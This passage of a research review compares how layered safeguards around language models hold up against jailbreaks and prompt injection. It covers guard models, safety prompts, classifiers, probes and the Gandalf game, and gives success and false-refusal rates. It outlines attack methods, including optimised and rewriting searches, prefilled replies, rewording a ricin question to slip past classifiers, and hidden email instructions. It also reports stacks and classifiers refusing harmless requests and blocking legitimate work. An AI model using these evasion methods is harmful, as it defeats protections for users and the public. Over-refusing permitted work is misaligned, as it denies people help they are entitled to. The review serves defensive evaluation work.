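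The guard lowered the rewriting attack's success rate by only 3 percentage points, compared with 15 for the safety prompt. The paper still calls the guard useful because 81% of the rewriting attacks failed against it, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all. A tester who ran only the optimised search would keep the guard and drop the prompt, and one who ran only the rewriting attack would probably do the opposite.

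#### Where the failures overlap

To measure overlap on exact texts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 final prompts from the optimised searches, including those against the unprotected model, and tested every safeguard on all of them. Neither the improbable-text filter nor the early probe blocked a single prompt, so each had a correlation of 1.0 with the other and with the unprotected model. Without the unprotected model in the comparison, a tester could mistake the correlation between the two safeguards for evidence of an identical blind spot.

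A high block rate can also be misleading. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts collected on Llama-2 but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

The separate attacks gave no clear evidence that any two safeguards shared a weakness. On Vicuna, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair exceeded that by more than the measurement error. Most of the overlap again arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

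### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the optimised search against complete stacks. Almost nothing got through when the guard was included, so they tested the other six safeguards without it. When the attacker targeted the six together, 57.3% of the requests succeeded, compared with 64.7% against the best single safeguard, an improvement of about 7 points. The separate tests had suggested an improvement of about 17 points, because 47.3% of the requests had succeeded against every one of the six.

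Chance could produce much of the difference that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between the layers. A request counts towards the 47.3% only if the attacker succeeds in six separate searches, and each search sometimes fails by chance. By the formula, two separate attacks on the unprotected model, each with a success rate of 74% and with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on 0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26, or about 67%, of requests. Two layers that did nothing would therefore have a predicted rate of 67% and a measured rate of 74%. Three of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested had very similar rates, with predictions of 65–67% and measurements of 72–76%. Chance has a larger effect with six searches. Combining separate tests does underestimate the risk, as the paper concludes, but the gap doesn't show that the layers interfered with each other. A fair control would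 combine the same number of attacks on the unprotected model.

The evidence of interference is much better for false refusals, because testing harmless requests doesn't involve searching for an attack. The full stack refused 83 of the 100 harmless requests instead of the predicted 60, and no safeguard had refused any of the extra 23 alone. The result was the same in all three runs. The safety prompt and the scrambling wrapper both change what the model receives, and together they apparently caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack answered only two of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench.

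| Configuration on Vicuna | Attack success, optimised search | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3.0% | 26% |
| The other six | 57.3% | 82% |
| All seven | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard lowered attack success by 0.7 points, which could be chance, and more than tripled false refusals. Removing the guard from the full stack raised attack success by 55 points and lowered false refusals by only one point. Nearly all the protection came from the guard, and the rewriting attacker was much better at getting past the guard, so this attacker may succeed against the full stack more than 2.3% of the time.

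The results for Llama-2 were less informative because it refuses so readily. The optimised search never got past the full stack in 300 attempts, but the stack also refused every harmless request. Without the guard, the six remaining safeguards let through 6.3%, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate tests.

Both target models date from 2023 and have 7 billion parameters, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter guard that protected them. Such models can be weak at refusing harmful requests. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tried each plainly worded harmful request 15 times and got harmful answers to 83% of the requests from a Vicuna model and 5% from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that Anthropic has since superseded. The results for particular safeguards on Vicuna therefore poorly predict how those safeguards would perform on a current frontier model.

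Defences stacked around an agent can interfere with one another in the same way. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 66 arrangements of 13 defences against instructions planted in the material an agent reads. Without defences, the agent completed 80% of its harmless tasks. One stack of four defences stopped every attack in a fixed set but cut completion to 5%. They traced 30 of that stack's 38 failures to interactions between defences, such as one layer deleting evidence that a later layer needed to approve an action. Repairing these interactions raised completion to 35%, and the stack still stopped every attack in the fixed set.

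### Gandalf the Red

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for stacking. Gandalf is an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. Players see the replies and can adjust their next attempt. A correct password proves that an attack worked, so the researchers needed no grader to judge harm. They collected 279,675 prompts, assigning players at random to one of three OpenAI models and varying the order of the defences.

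Three of the levels each tested one main defence: a check for forbidden words, a second call to the language model to look for leaks, or a long, detailed system prompt. The final level combined all three. Everyone who played it had already beaten each defence separately, yet only 2.9% to 6.4% beat the combination, depending on the chatbot's task. Sessions where the player gave up counted as failures, so these rates understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

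The researchers then took the last prompt from each session on the three single-defence levels, dropped those that a weak system prompt already blocked, and sent the rest to each of the three defences. All three defences blocked 14.5% of these prompts, and at least one blocked 87%. Each defence caught some attacks that the other two missed.

| Rule for blocking | Replayed attacks blocked | Borderline harmless requests allowed |
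|---|---|---|
| Block if any defence objects | 87% | 62% |
| Block only if all three object | 15% | 99% |

The extra protection again blocked many harmless requests, although the researchers had written these 60 requests to trigger the defences. The second call to the language model was also a weaker defence than expected. Pfister and colleagues think this is partly because it used the same model as the chatbot, so an attack that worked on one tended to work on the other.

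### How both findings can hold

The replay in *Gandalf the Red* measured how much the defences overlapped on unchanged prompts. Players had written each successful prompt to beat one particular defence, so it isn't surprising that a different defence often caught it. Nobody could revise a prompt after another defence had blocked it. The 87% therefore shows that the defences respond to different features of a prompt, but it doesn't show how many attacks would still fail if attackers rewrote them.

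The game's final level is closer to the attack on a complete stack. The separate results greatly understated the defences' combined strength, because every player had beaten all three separately but very few beat the combination. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the separate results overstated it. Because the error can go in either direction, it is hard to correct for, so the complete system needs its own test.

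The layers and the attackers also differed. Each of the game's defences blocked many attempts, whereas most of the safeguards around Vicuna had almost no effect on the optimised search. The search could read the model's output probabilities and test hundreds of candidates for every request. The players also adapted, but they saw only the chatbot's replies. With GPT-3.5 as a general chatbot, players who beat the final level needed 42 attempts on average, compared with 28 for the detailed prompt alone.

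Luo and Han also favour combining defences. After testing 15 defences and 19 attacks, they found that well-chosen combinations made models much safer with little loss of usefulness. Of the five attacks they used to compare defences, two reused prompts optimised on other models and two relied on fixed templates. Their recommendations are most useful against attackers who use ready-made jailbreaks, and perhaps less useful against those who study the deployed defences.

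### Attacking every configuration afresh

Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures show how reusing attack prompts can overstate a safeguard's effect. In one run, attack prompts found against the unprotected Vicuna succeeded 76% of the time with no safeguard, 68% with the safety prompt and 54% with the scrambling wrapper. Those results alone would suggest that the safety prompt cut the success rate by 8 percentage points and the wrapper by 22. When the attacker searched against each safeguard directly, the safety prompt's effect disappeared and the wrapper's fell to 9 points.

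Reused attacks can also make a longer stack look better than a shorter one. Fixed attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time against the four-defence stack of Chen and colleagues, and 0.4% of the time against a stack of two other defences. When the researchers wrote attacks for each complete stack, both rates rose to 8.0%. The longer stack was also far less usable, as the agent completed 5% of its harmless tasks with it, against 77.5% with the shorter one.

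In an ablation, the tester should keep the same list of harmful requests but search for a new disguise for each request in every configuration, including the one with no safeguards. The tester can then still compare outcomes request by request. Each search should have the same information about the defences, the same starting prompts and the same number of attempts. If only the attacks on protected configurations start from prompts that already work, those attacks benefit from extra searching, and the layers will look less effective than they are.

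The tester should use at least two kinds of attack, because one can miss a weakness that another finds easily, as happened with the guard model. The tester needs to run each attack several times to separate a layer's effect from chance variation in the attack search. The tester should also send harmless requests through every combination of layers tested, because a combination's false refusal rate can't be worked out from the rates of its individual layers.

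Testing eight configurations on 100 requests, with three runs per request and 720 candidates per search, takes about 1.7 million candidate prompts. A team that can't run that many could attack only the full system and the versions with one layer removed, or use an attack that needs fewer attempts, such as the rewriting attack, which needed about 58,000 candidates for the same number of searches. Testing fewer configurations is better than testing all eight with prompts that were found by attacking only one of them.

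A fresh search can still be too weak. The optimised search succeeded on 15% of requests against the unprotected Llama-2 and on 50% against Llama-2 with the scrambling wrapper. The prompts found against the wrapped model also succeeded against the unprotected model 42% of the time, so most of the difference came from a poor search against the unprotected model. Replaying prompts across configurations can reveal this kind of error, but the replayed results shouldn't replace the scores from fresh searches. When a replayed prompt does better than the fresh search, the tester should search again in every configuration with a larger budget. If no attack succeeds even then, the tester should report that this attacker found none within that budget.

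## Why small open models and frontier models give different answers

Ablations on small open models often suggest that a system's safety comes from the layers around the model, such as a safety prompt or guardrail, while tests of frontier models, the most capable ones from the leading developers, often suggest that it comes from training. Mistral 7B fully answered 64% of the unsafe XSTest requests without a safety prompt and 3.5% with one, so the prompt prevented most of the full answers. A typical frontier model refuses nearly all such requests without a safety prompt or guardrail, so adding one can prevent very few more unsafe answers.

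This pattern applies to plainly worded harmful requests. It weakens when attackers disguise their requests or hide instructions in documents, and it reverses in a few fields, such as chemical and biological weapons, where frontier developers rely heavily on added classifiers. Comparing "small open" with "frontier" models also mixes together the effects of a model's size, whether its weights are public, and how much safety training it has had.

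### The Mistral-7B grid

Abdulkadir's 48 configurations of Mistral-7B-Instruct look like a good test of the pattern in small models, because they cover every combination of four safety instructions and three filter settings. Two of the instructions dealt with jailbreaks. One told the model not to go along with attempts to bypass its rules, and the other told it not to role-play as an unsafe system. The remaining two prohibited malware, one in general terms and one with specific patterns of refusal.

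The filter was a classifier that read the request and the answer together. It replaced the answer with a fixed refusal if the estimated probability of harm reached 0.5 on the "mild" setting or 0.8 on the "strict" one. The names are the wrong way round, because the mild setting replaces every answer the strict one would, and more. The table shows attack success on 50 malware requests and 50 well-known jailbreak prompts, across all combinations of instructions.

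| Filter | Malware: average | Malware: range | Jailbreaks: range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 44–60% | 96–100% |
| Mild | 44% | 38–48% | 88–90% |
| Strict | about 47% | 38–54% | 90–94% |

Neither the filter nor the safety instructions had an effect like that of Mistral's safety prompt on XSTest. The paper illustrates the filter's effect with a fall in malware attack success from 48% to 38%, on the strict setting with no instructions, but 38% was the lowest of the strict results. Averaged over the instructions, the strict setting lowered the rate by only two or three percentage points. The safety instructions did no better. Without the filter, malware attack success averaged 51% with the general prohibition on malware and 49% without it.

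The grading probably explains much of this. Abdulkadir used the same classifier as the filter and as the judge, and acknowledges that they share blind spots. A more basic problem is that the judge counted 44% of the malware attacks and 90% of the jailbreaks as successes on the mild setting, where the filter replaces every answer that the classifier scores at 0.5 or above. A judge with the same threshold should find almost nothing harmful left. Most likely, the classifier flags a refusal as harmful when the request it answers is harmful. A judge with a lower threshold than the filter's could also produce this result, but the paper doesn't give the judge's threshold. If the classifier does flag refusals, the grid also misses the model's own refusals, and a safety prompt that worked perfectly would look useless.

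The classifier flagged 42% of the exchanges on harmless requests when the system had no instructions or filter, and 22% with the mild filter. The paper treats this drop as better behavior, but some of it must be false refusals, because the filter can only change an answer by replacing it with a refusal.

The grid is therefore weak evidence for or against the pattern. The XSTest comparison of Mistral 7B with and without its prompt supports the pattern better, as does the guardrail that Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed around a small Qwen model, which prevented 510 answers to a set of 720 harmful prompts. The pattern has exceptions even among small models. With no safeguards, for example, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to only 7% of plain requests.

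### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 test

For the frontier half, *Quantifying the Safety Tax* describes a practitioner's experiment from March 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic has since superseded. The practitioner compared three configurations, with GPT-5 as the judge:

- a carefully written system prompt with a list of prohibitions
- Guardrails AI, a library that made the model return its answer in a fixed format, including a true-or-false field called "is_safe"
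- NeMo Guardrails, a library that checked the request before the model answered and the answer afterwards

The model resisted 108 of 110 direct harmful requests with only the system prompt, and the system stopped all 110 with either library. The difference of two requests could easily be chance, and even stopping all 110 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to nearly 3%.

The post concludes that Sonnet 4.5 "simply refuses these requests on its own", but every configuration in the experiment included the system prompt, so the results can't separate the prompt's contribution from the training's. A study of attacks that added no defences makes the conclusion more plausible. In it, Li and colleagues sent Sonnet 4.5 plain harmful requests from two public sets, and the model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% and 1.5% of them. Those rates are close to the 1.8% in the practitioner's test, though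 the requests and the judge were different.

In the same experiment, the guardrail's effect also depended on the type of attack. The practitioner tested emails with hidden instructions, taken from a public prompt-injection challenge. With only the system prompt, 28.9% of these attacks succeeded. Adding NeMo Guardrails cut that to 10.5%, a reduction of 18.4 percentage points. With the same model and library, the reduction on direct requests was at most 1.8 points.

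Guardrails AI didn't help against the hidden instructions, 31.0% of which got through. In this setup, the library only checked that the model's output had the right format. A model that had followed the attacker's instructions would label its own answer safe, and the library would pass it on. This "guardrail" was therefore closer to a prompt asking the model to judge its own answers, which shows why it's important to check what a product does before counting it as a separate layer.

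NeMo Guardrails blocked none of 241 harmless questions with alarming wording, and Guardrails AI blocked six. NeMo's checking instructions explicitly allowed educational questions and words with double meanings, which probably suited this set of questions unusually well. The extra checks increased token use by 65%. Some of the figures may be unreliable because the post gives 500 requests per configuration but describes groups of 110, 250 and 250, which total 610.

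### Size, openness and safety training

Mistral 7B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show why their answers differ. Li and colleagues tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, so the effect of size can be examined separately. They used five sets of harmful requests, two of which included 56 kinds of jailbreak. They also tried attacks that added a sentence imitating the start of the model's reasoning, such as one saying that it needed to find ways to carry out the request. They placed this sentence either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the model's reply.

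For each model and each set, the researchers took the highest attack success rate across these variations, then averaged over the five sets. This ranks models by their weakest performance on each set, so the ranking may differ from one based on plain requests.

Size did not predict safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest of all 32 models, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, which is about six times its size. Llama-3.1-8B was also safer than Seed-OSS-36B, a larger model released a year later. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, is a further counterexample from outside this study, because DeepSeek's risk control cut its unsafe answers under jailbreaks from 86% to 4%.

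Openness doesn't explain the difference either, since GPT-OSS-20B is an open model. However, public weights let an attacker run a model privately, write the first words of its reply and let it continue, which bypasses the point where a refusal would normally begin. The stronger version of this attack raised attack success 3.4-fold on average when the open models answered without long reasoning.

Some commercial services offered the same option. The table shows attack success on AdvBench, a set of plain harmful instructions, with and without an attempt to write the start of the model's reply. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

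| Model and interface | Plain request | With a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, fill-in-the-middle | 40.6% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |

Without an attack, the rate of unsafe answers is between 0.2% and 2.5% in every row except the one for DeepSeek's fill-in-the-middle interface, which completes a gap in a text. These models would therefore have looked almost equally safe in a test with plain requests, but with a supplied opening their rates ranged from 0.2% to 84%. An output guardrail could have prevented much harm from the Gemini models and very little from GPT-5.2. The interface alone can matter as much as the choice of model. Without any attack,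 DeepSeek V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1.7% of the requests through chat and 40.6% through fill-in-the-middle, presumably because its safety training had used the chat format.

Training explains more of the difference in answers than size or openness does. The clearest case in the study is Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which DeepSeek trained further on R1's reasoning. On AdvBench, with imitation reasoning added to the user's message, the attack success rate was 7.9% for the original model and 58.6% for the retrained version, though both have the same number of parameters and public weights. Removing a guardrail would therefore have a much larger effect on the retrained version, and someone comparing the results might wrongly conclude that the guardrail had improved.

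Developers rarely publish how much safety training their models receive, so Li and colleagues could not compare it across model families, and a family's ranking shows only the combined result of its data and methods. The study also measured underlying models and attacks, not prompts or guardrails, so it can show how much harm is left for an added layer to prevent but not how much of that harm a particular layer would prevent.

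### What explains the small effects on frontier models

One explanation is the floor effect. If the underlying model fails on only 1.8% of plain requests, even a perfect guardrail can lower attack success by only 1.8 percentage points, much as in the invented example of the strongly trained system. If this explains the small effects on frontier models, the same layer should have a larger effect on the same model when the requests are harder. This happened with the hidden instructions in the Sonnet 4.5 test.

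Heavier safety training therefore produces the floor effect. It brings failures on plain requests close to zero, so a test made of such requests leaves the safety prompt and input guardrail almost nothing to prevent.

#### Following instructions

Better instruction following may not make added layers less important, because it should make a safety prompt more effective. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) found that instructions to avoid bias and discrimination began to work reliably at about 22 billion parameters, and that their effect usually grew with model size and with more RLHF. That threshold is not general, since Mistral 7B responded strongly to a safety prompt later the same year, though on a different kind of task. But if larger models gain more from instructions, the reason safety prompts have little effect on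 frontier models must be that those models have few failures to correct.

Prompts still change how frontier models behave when a test leaves room for improvement. In the follow-up to the Harvard experiment, every safety prompt raised refusals on three commercial models, and xAI credits the policy in Grok 4's system prompt with a large reduction in harmful answers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt further strengthened the model's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the same for single requests and for longer conversations.

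These comparisons come from the developer's own harder tests. For example, Fable 5.1 without a prompt failed on 5.33% of Anthropic's strictly graded requests, nearly three times the failure rate in the practitioner's test of Sonnet 4.5. The comparisons also lack a neutral prompt, so they can't isolate the effect of the safety instructions.

#### Reasoning

Li and colleagues found that, for requests without a supplied opening, models gave more unsafe responses when they reasoned before answering. The long reasoning of many newer models therefore does not seem to explain why they refuse more. They ran four models on SORRY-Bench with reasoning on and off, and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. On average, 16.3% of responses were unsafe with reasoning and 9.3% without it. Most of the increase came from harmful content in the reasoning itself.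 With reasoning on, 10.8% of final answers were unsafe, still slightly more than without reasoning.

Reasoning helped against the strongest attacks. When the start of its response was written for it, GPT-OSS-120B gave unsafe responses to 35.2% of AdvBench requests without long reasoning and 0% with it. In some of the paper's examples, models identified the problem partway through and changed course. Reasoning may therefore explain how some models resist attacks that would otherwise defeat their training, but it does not explain well why they refuse plain requests.

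A narrower explanation is that some models reason about a written policy, as xAI says Grok 4 did when its system prompt contained a refusal policy. If the policy is in the prompt, removing the prompt also removes the text that the model reasons about, so this explanation predicts that the safety prompt has a larger effect on such models. If the model learned the policy during training, removing the prompt would change much less. A tester could distinguish the two cases by running the model with reasoning on and off, each with and without the policy in its prompt. Li and colleagues' comparison can't distinguish them because they didn't vary any written policy.

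#### Weaker guards

A guardrail might also add little to a frontier model because it is usually a smaller model and may not understand requests that the larger model can. The evidence is mixed. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series on the same amount of data, and the larger ones consistently caught more jailbreaks. But their improved system used classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more capable model, and still cut attack success from 86% to under 5%. This suggests that a guardrail can be very good at the one subject it was trained on even if it is less capable overall than the model it protects.

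A guard can also use the larger model's internal activations. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on those of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe is just a weighted sum of the activations, converted to a probability, yet it caught nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. By the paper's estimate, such a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The probe's errors also overlapped less with the separate classifiers' errors than those classifiers' errors overlapped with each other, so combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone.

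#### Filters that a customer can't switch off

An outside tester may credit a model's training with refusals that came from the vendor's filters. Li and colleagues noticed that Grok 4.1 Fast returned errors from a separate safety mechanism, so its 7.3% result under attack applies to the whole service, not just the model. The GPT and Claude models mostly replied with ordinary refusals.

Hidden filters could have affected the Sonnet 4.5 test only slightly. Cunningham and colleagues built their production classifiers to guard that model, and if these were active during the test, they may have blocked some requests about weapons. But the classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, and the practitioner's set also included requests for phishing emails. The model must have refused those because of its training or the system prompt.

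Filters can also distort comparisons of ability. When Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026 after a US export ban, many users thought Anthropic had made it less capable. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside benchmarking firm soon found that the weights were unchanged and that the apparent decline came from a classifier sending the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8.

### Where the classifiers do most of the work

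The frontier pattern reverses when determined attackers focus on a narrow field. Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, and offered up to $15,000 for a method of extracting answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replayed a random 10% of the attack prompts against four configurations. An attack succeeded if the answer contained at least half as much of the relevant detail as a helpful-only model would normally give.

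| Configuration | Attack success | Reduction from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% | – |
| Safety training added | about 14% | about 2 points |
| Input classifier added | 2% | about 12 points |
| Output classifier added | 0.5% | 1.5 points |

Safety training prevented only about an eighth of the attacks that worked on the helpful-only model, and the two classifiers together prevented about 96% of those that remained. As in any design that adds layers one at a time, each layer's measured contribution depends on the order in which the layers were added. Without a run of the classifiers around the helpful-only model, we can't tell how much the training contributed to the final 0.5%.

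A model with no safety training failed to give a harmful answer 84% of the time. Sharma and colleagues think this is because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. One successful approach was to reword a question about extracting ricin as a vaguer one about extracting protein from beans. This kind of rewording may lead even an unrestricted model to leave out important details. The attackers had also written their prompts for the full system, and attacks designed for the unprotected model would have succeeded more often against it. The table therefore probably understates the classifiers' effect in percentage points.

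A second test supports this. It used improved classifiers that covered only chemical weapons, and automated jailbreaks that combined known techniques, ciphers, translations and rewordings. The researchers kept only prompts that had worked on a helpful-only model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 86% of the jailbreaks held back from the classifiers' training, and to fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

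Because every prompt had already worked on a helpful-only model, the 86% success rate means that safety training stopped about one in seven of these attacks, close to the one in eight it stopped in the first test. Both figures measure what safety training adds against people or programs trying to get around it. They don't apply to plain requests, which safety training handles much better.

The researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds partly to catch as many of their jailbreaks as possible. This may have slightly inflated the measured effect, but the effect is much too large to be explained that way.

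How often the classifiers refused ordinary traffic depended strongly on the version. The prototype that people attacked refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. The improved method, applied to the same broad range of weapons, had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic. The narrower version for chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations, with a larger rise for questions about chemistry. It also needed 23.7% more computing.

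### Four generations of the same guardrail

Cunningham and colleagues compared an updated version of that design with three successors. They didn't include a run without classifiers in the comparison, and used an unprotected model only as a standard for how detailed a harmful answer should be. Their figures therefore measure the differences between the guardrails, but not how much any of them adds to safety training.

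People attacked each system with eight questions about weapons. A "high-risk vulnerability" was an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The table shows how much computing each system uses relative to the oldest design.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
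| One classifier reading request and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most certain result. The improvement in security is harder to establish because so few attacks succeeded. If the newest system had been as vulnerable as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, with about a 12% chance of one or none. This calculation overstates the evidence for improvement because it treats the attempts as independent, when one person may try hundreds of variations on one idea. The systems also protected different models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because the classifiers largely determine how well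 the whole system resists attack. Their argument fits the earlier results for jailbreaks, though it would be implausible for plain requests.

The paper contrasts the newest system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Most of that difference can't come from the new design, because the updated version of the old design refused only 0.073%. That updated version had a different subject and different thresholds from those in the earlier paper.

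None of the paid attackers found a method that made the newest system answer all eight questions, even with half the detail an unprotected model gives. However, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, after substantial effort and with automated tools. An attacker who gets past classifiers may also get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that split up a request and disguised the reply, and applied them to harmless but difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other.

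### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now sells one model with two levels of safeguards, which comes close to an ablation. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is available to everyone and has additional classifiers for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can access it directly.

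Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In one test, the model turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, though the test environment lacked some of the browser's usual protections. In another, based on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, it achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs.

Anthropic gives no separate results for Fable 5.1 on these tests. All of the tests consistently triggered its classifiers, and on most interfaces a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, so the company concludes that Fable's performance is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore reduce the hacking ability available to a user from that of the strongest model for hacking that Anthropic had released to that of an older model.

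These results measure the model's ability, so they don't give an attack success rate. The model was working on set tasks in a contained environment, where complying was appropriate, and it might refuse a real criminal. But the results suggest that safety training doesn't reliably stop the model from writing exploits when a request looks like legitimate research. For such requests, the classifiers provide most of the protection, but in doing so they also block some legitimate work.

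According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, because the cybersecurity classifiers interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking. For biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of requests passed to the weaker model by about 85%. This implies that most of the requests passed on before the update were ones Anthropic no longer thought it necessary to block, such as questions about how to interpret laboratory results.

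Figures for blocked attacks are harder to interpret. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak that led to the US export controls in more than 99% of cases. This result covers one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against an attacker who had adapted to it.

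Switching to another model can create a weakness. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5.1 system ran on the fallback model. If Mythos 5.1 would have resisted the same attacks, the classifiers made the system less safe in those cases, although they may have prevented many other attacks.

Anthropic kept the arrangement for its next release, in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, and organisations must still apply for access to Mythos. An approved organisation could send identical requests to both and compare the results without the differences in size and training that confuse most comparisons between models. But Mythos still has some safeguards, so even this comparison would probably understate what the full set contributes.
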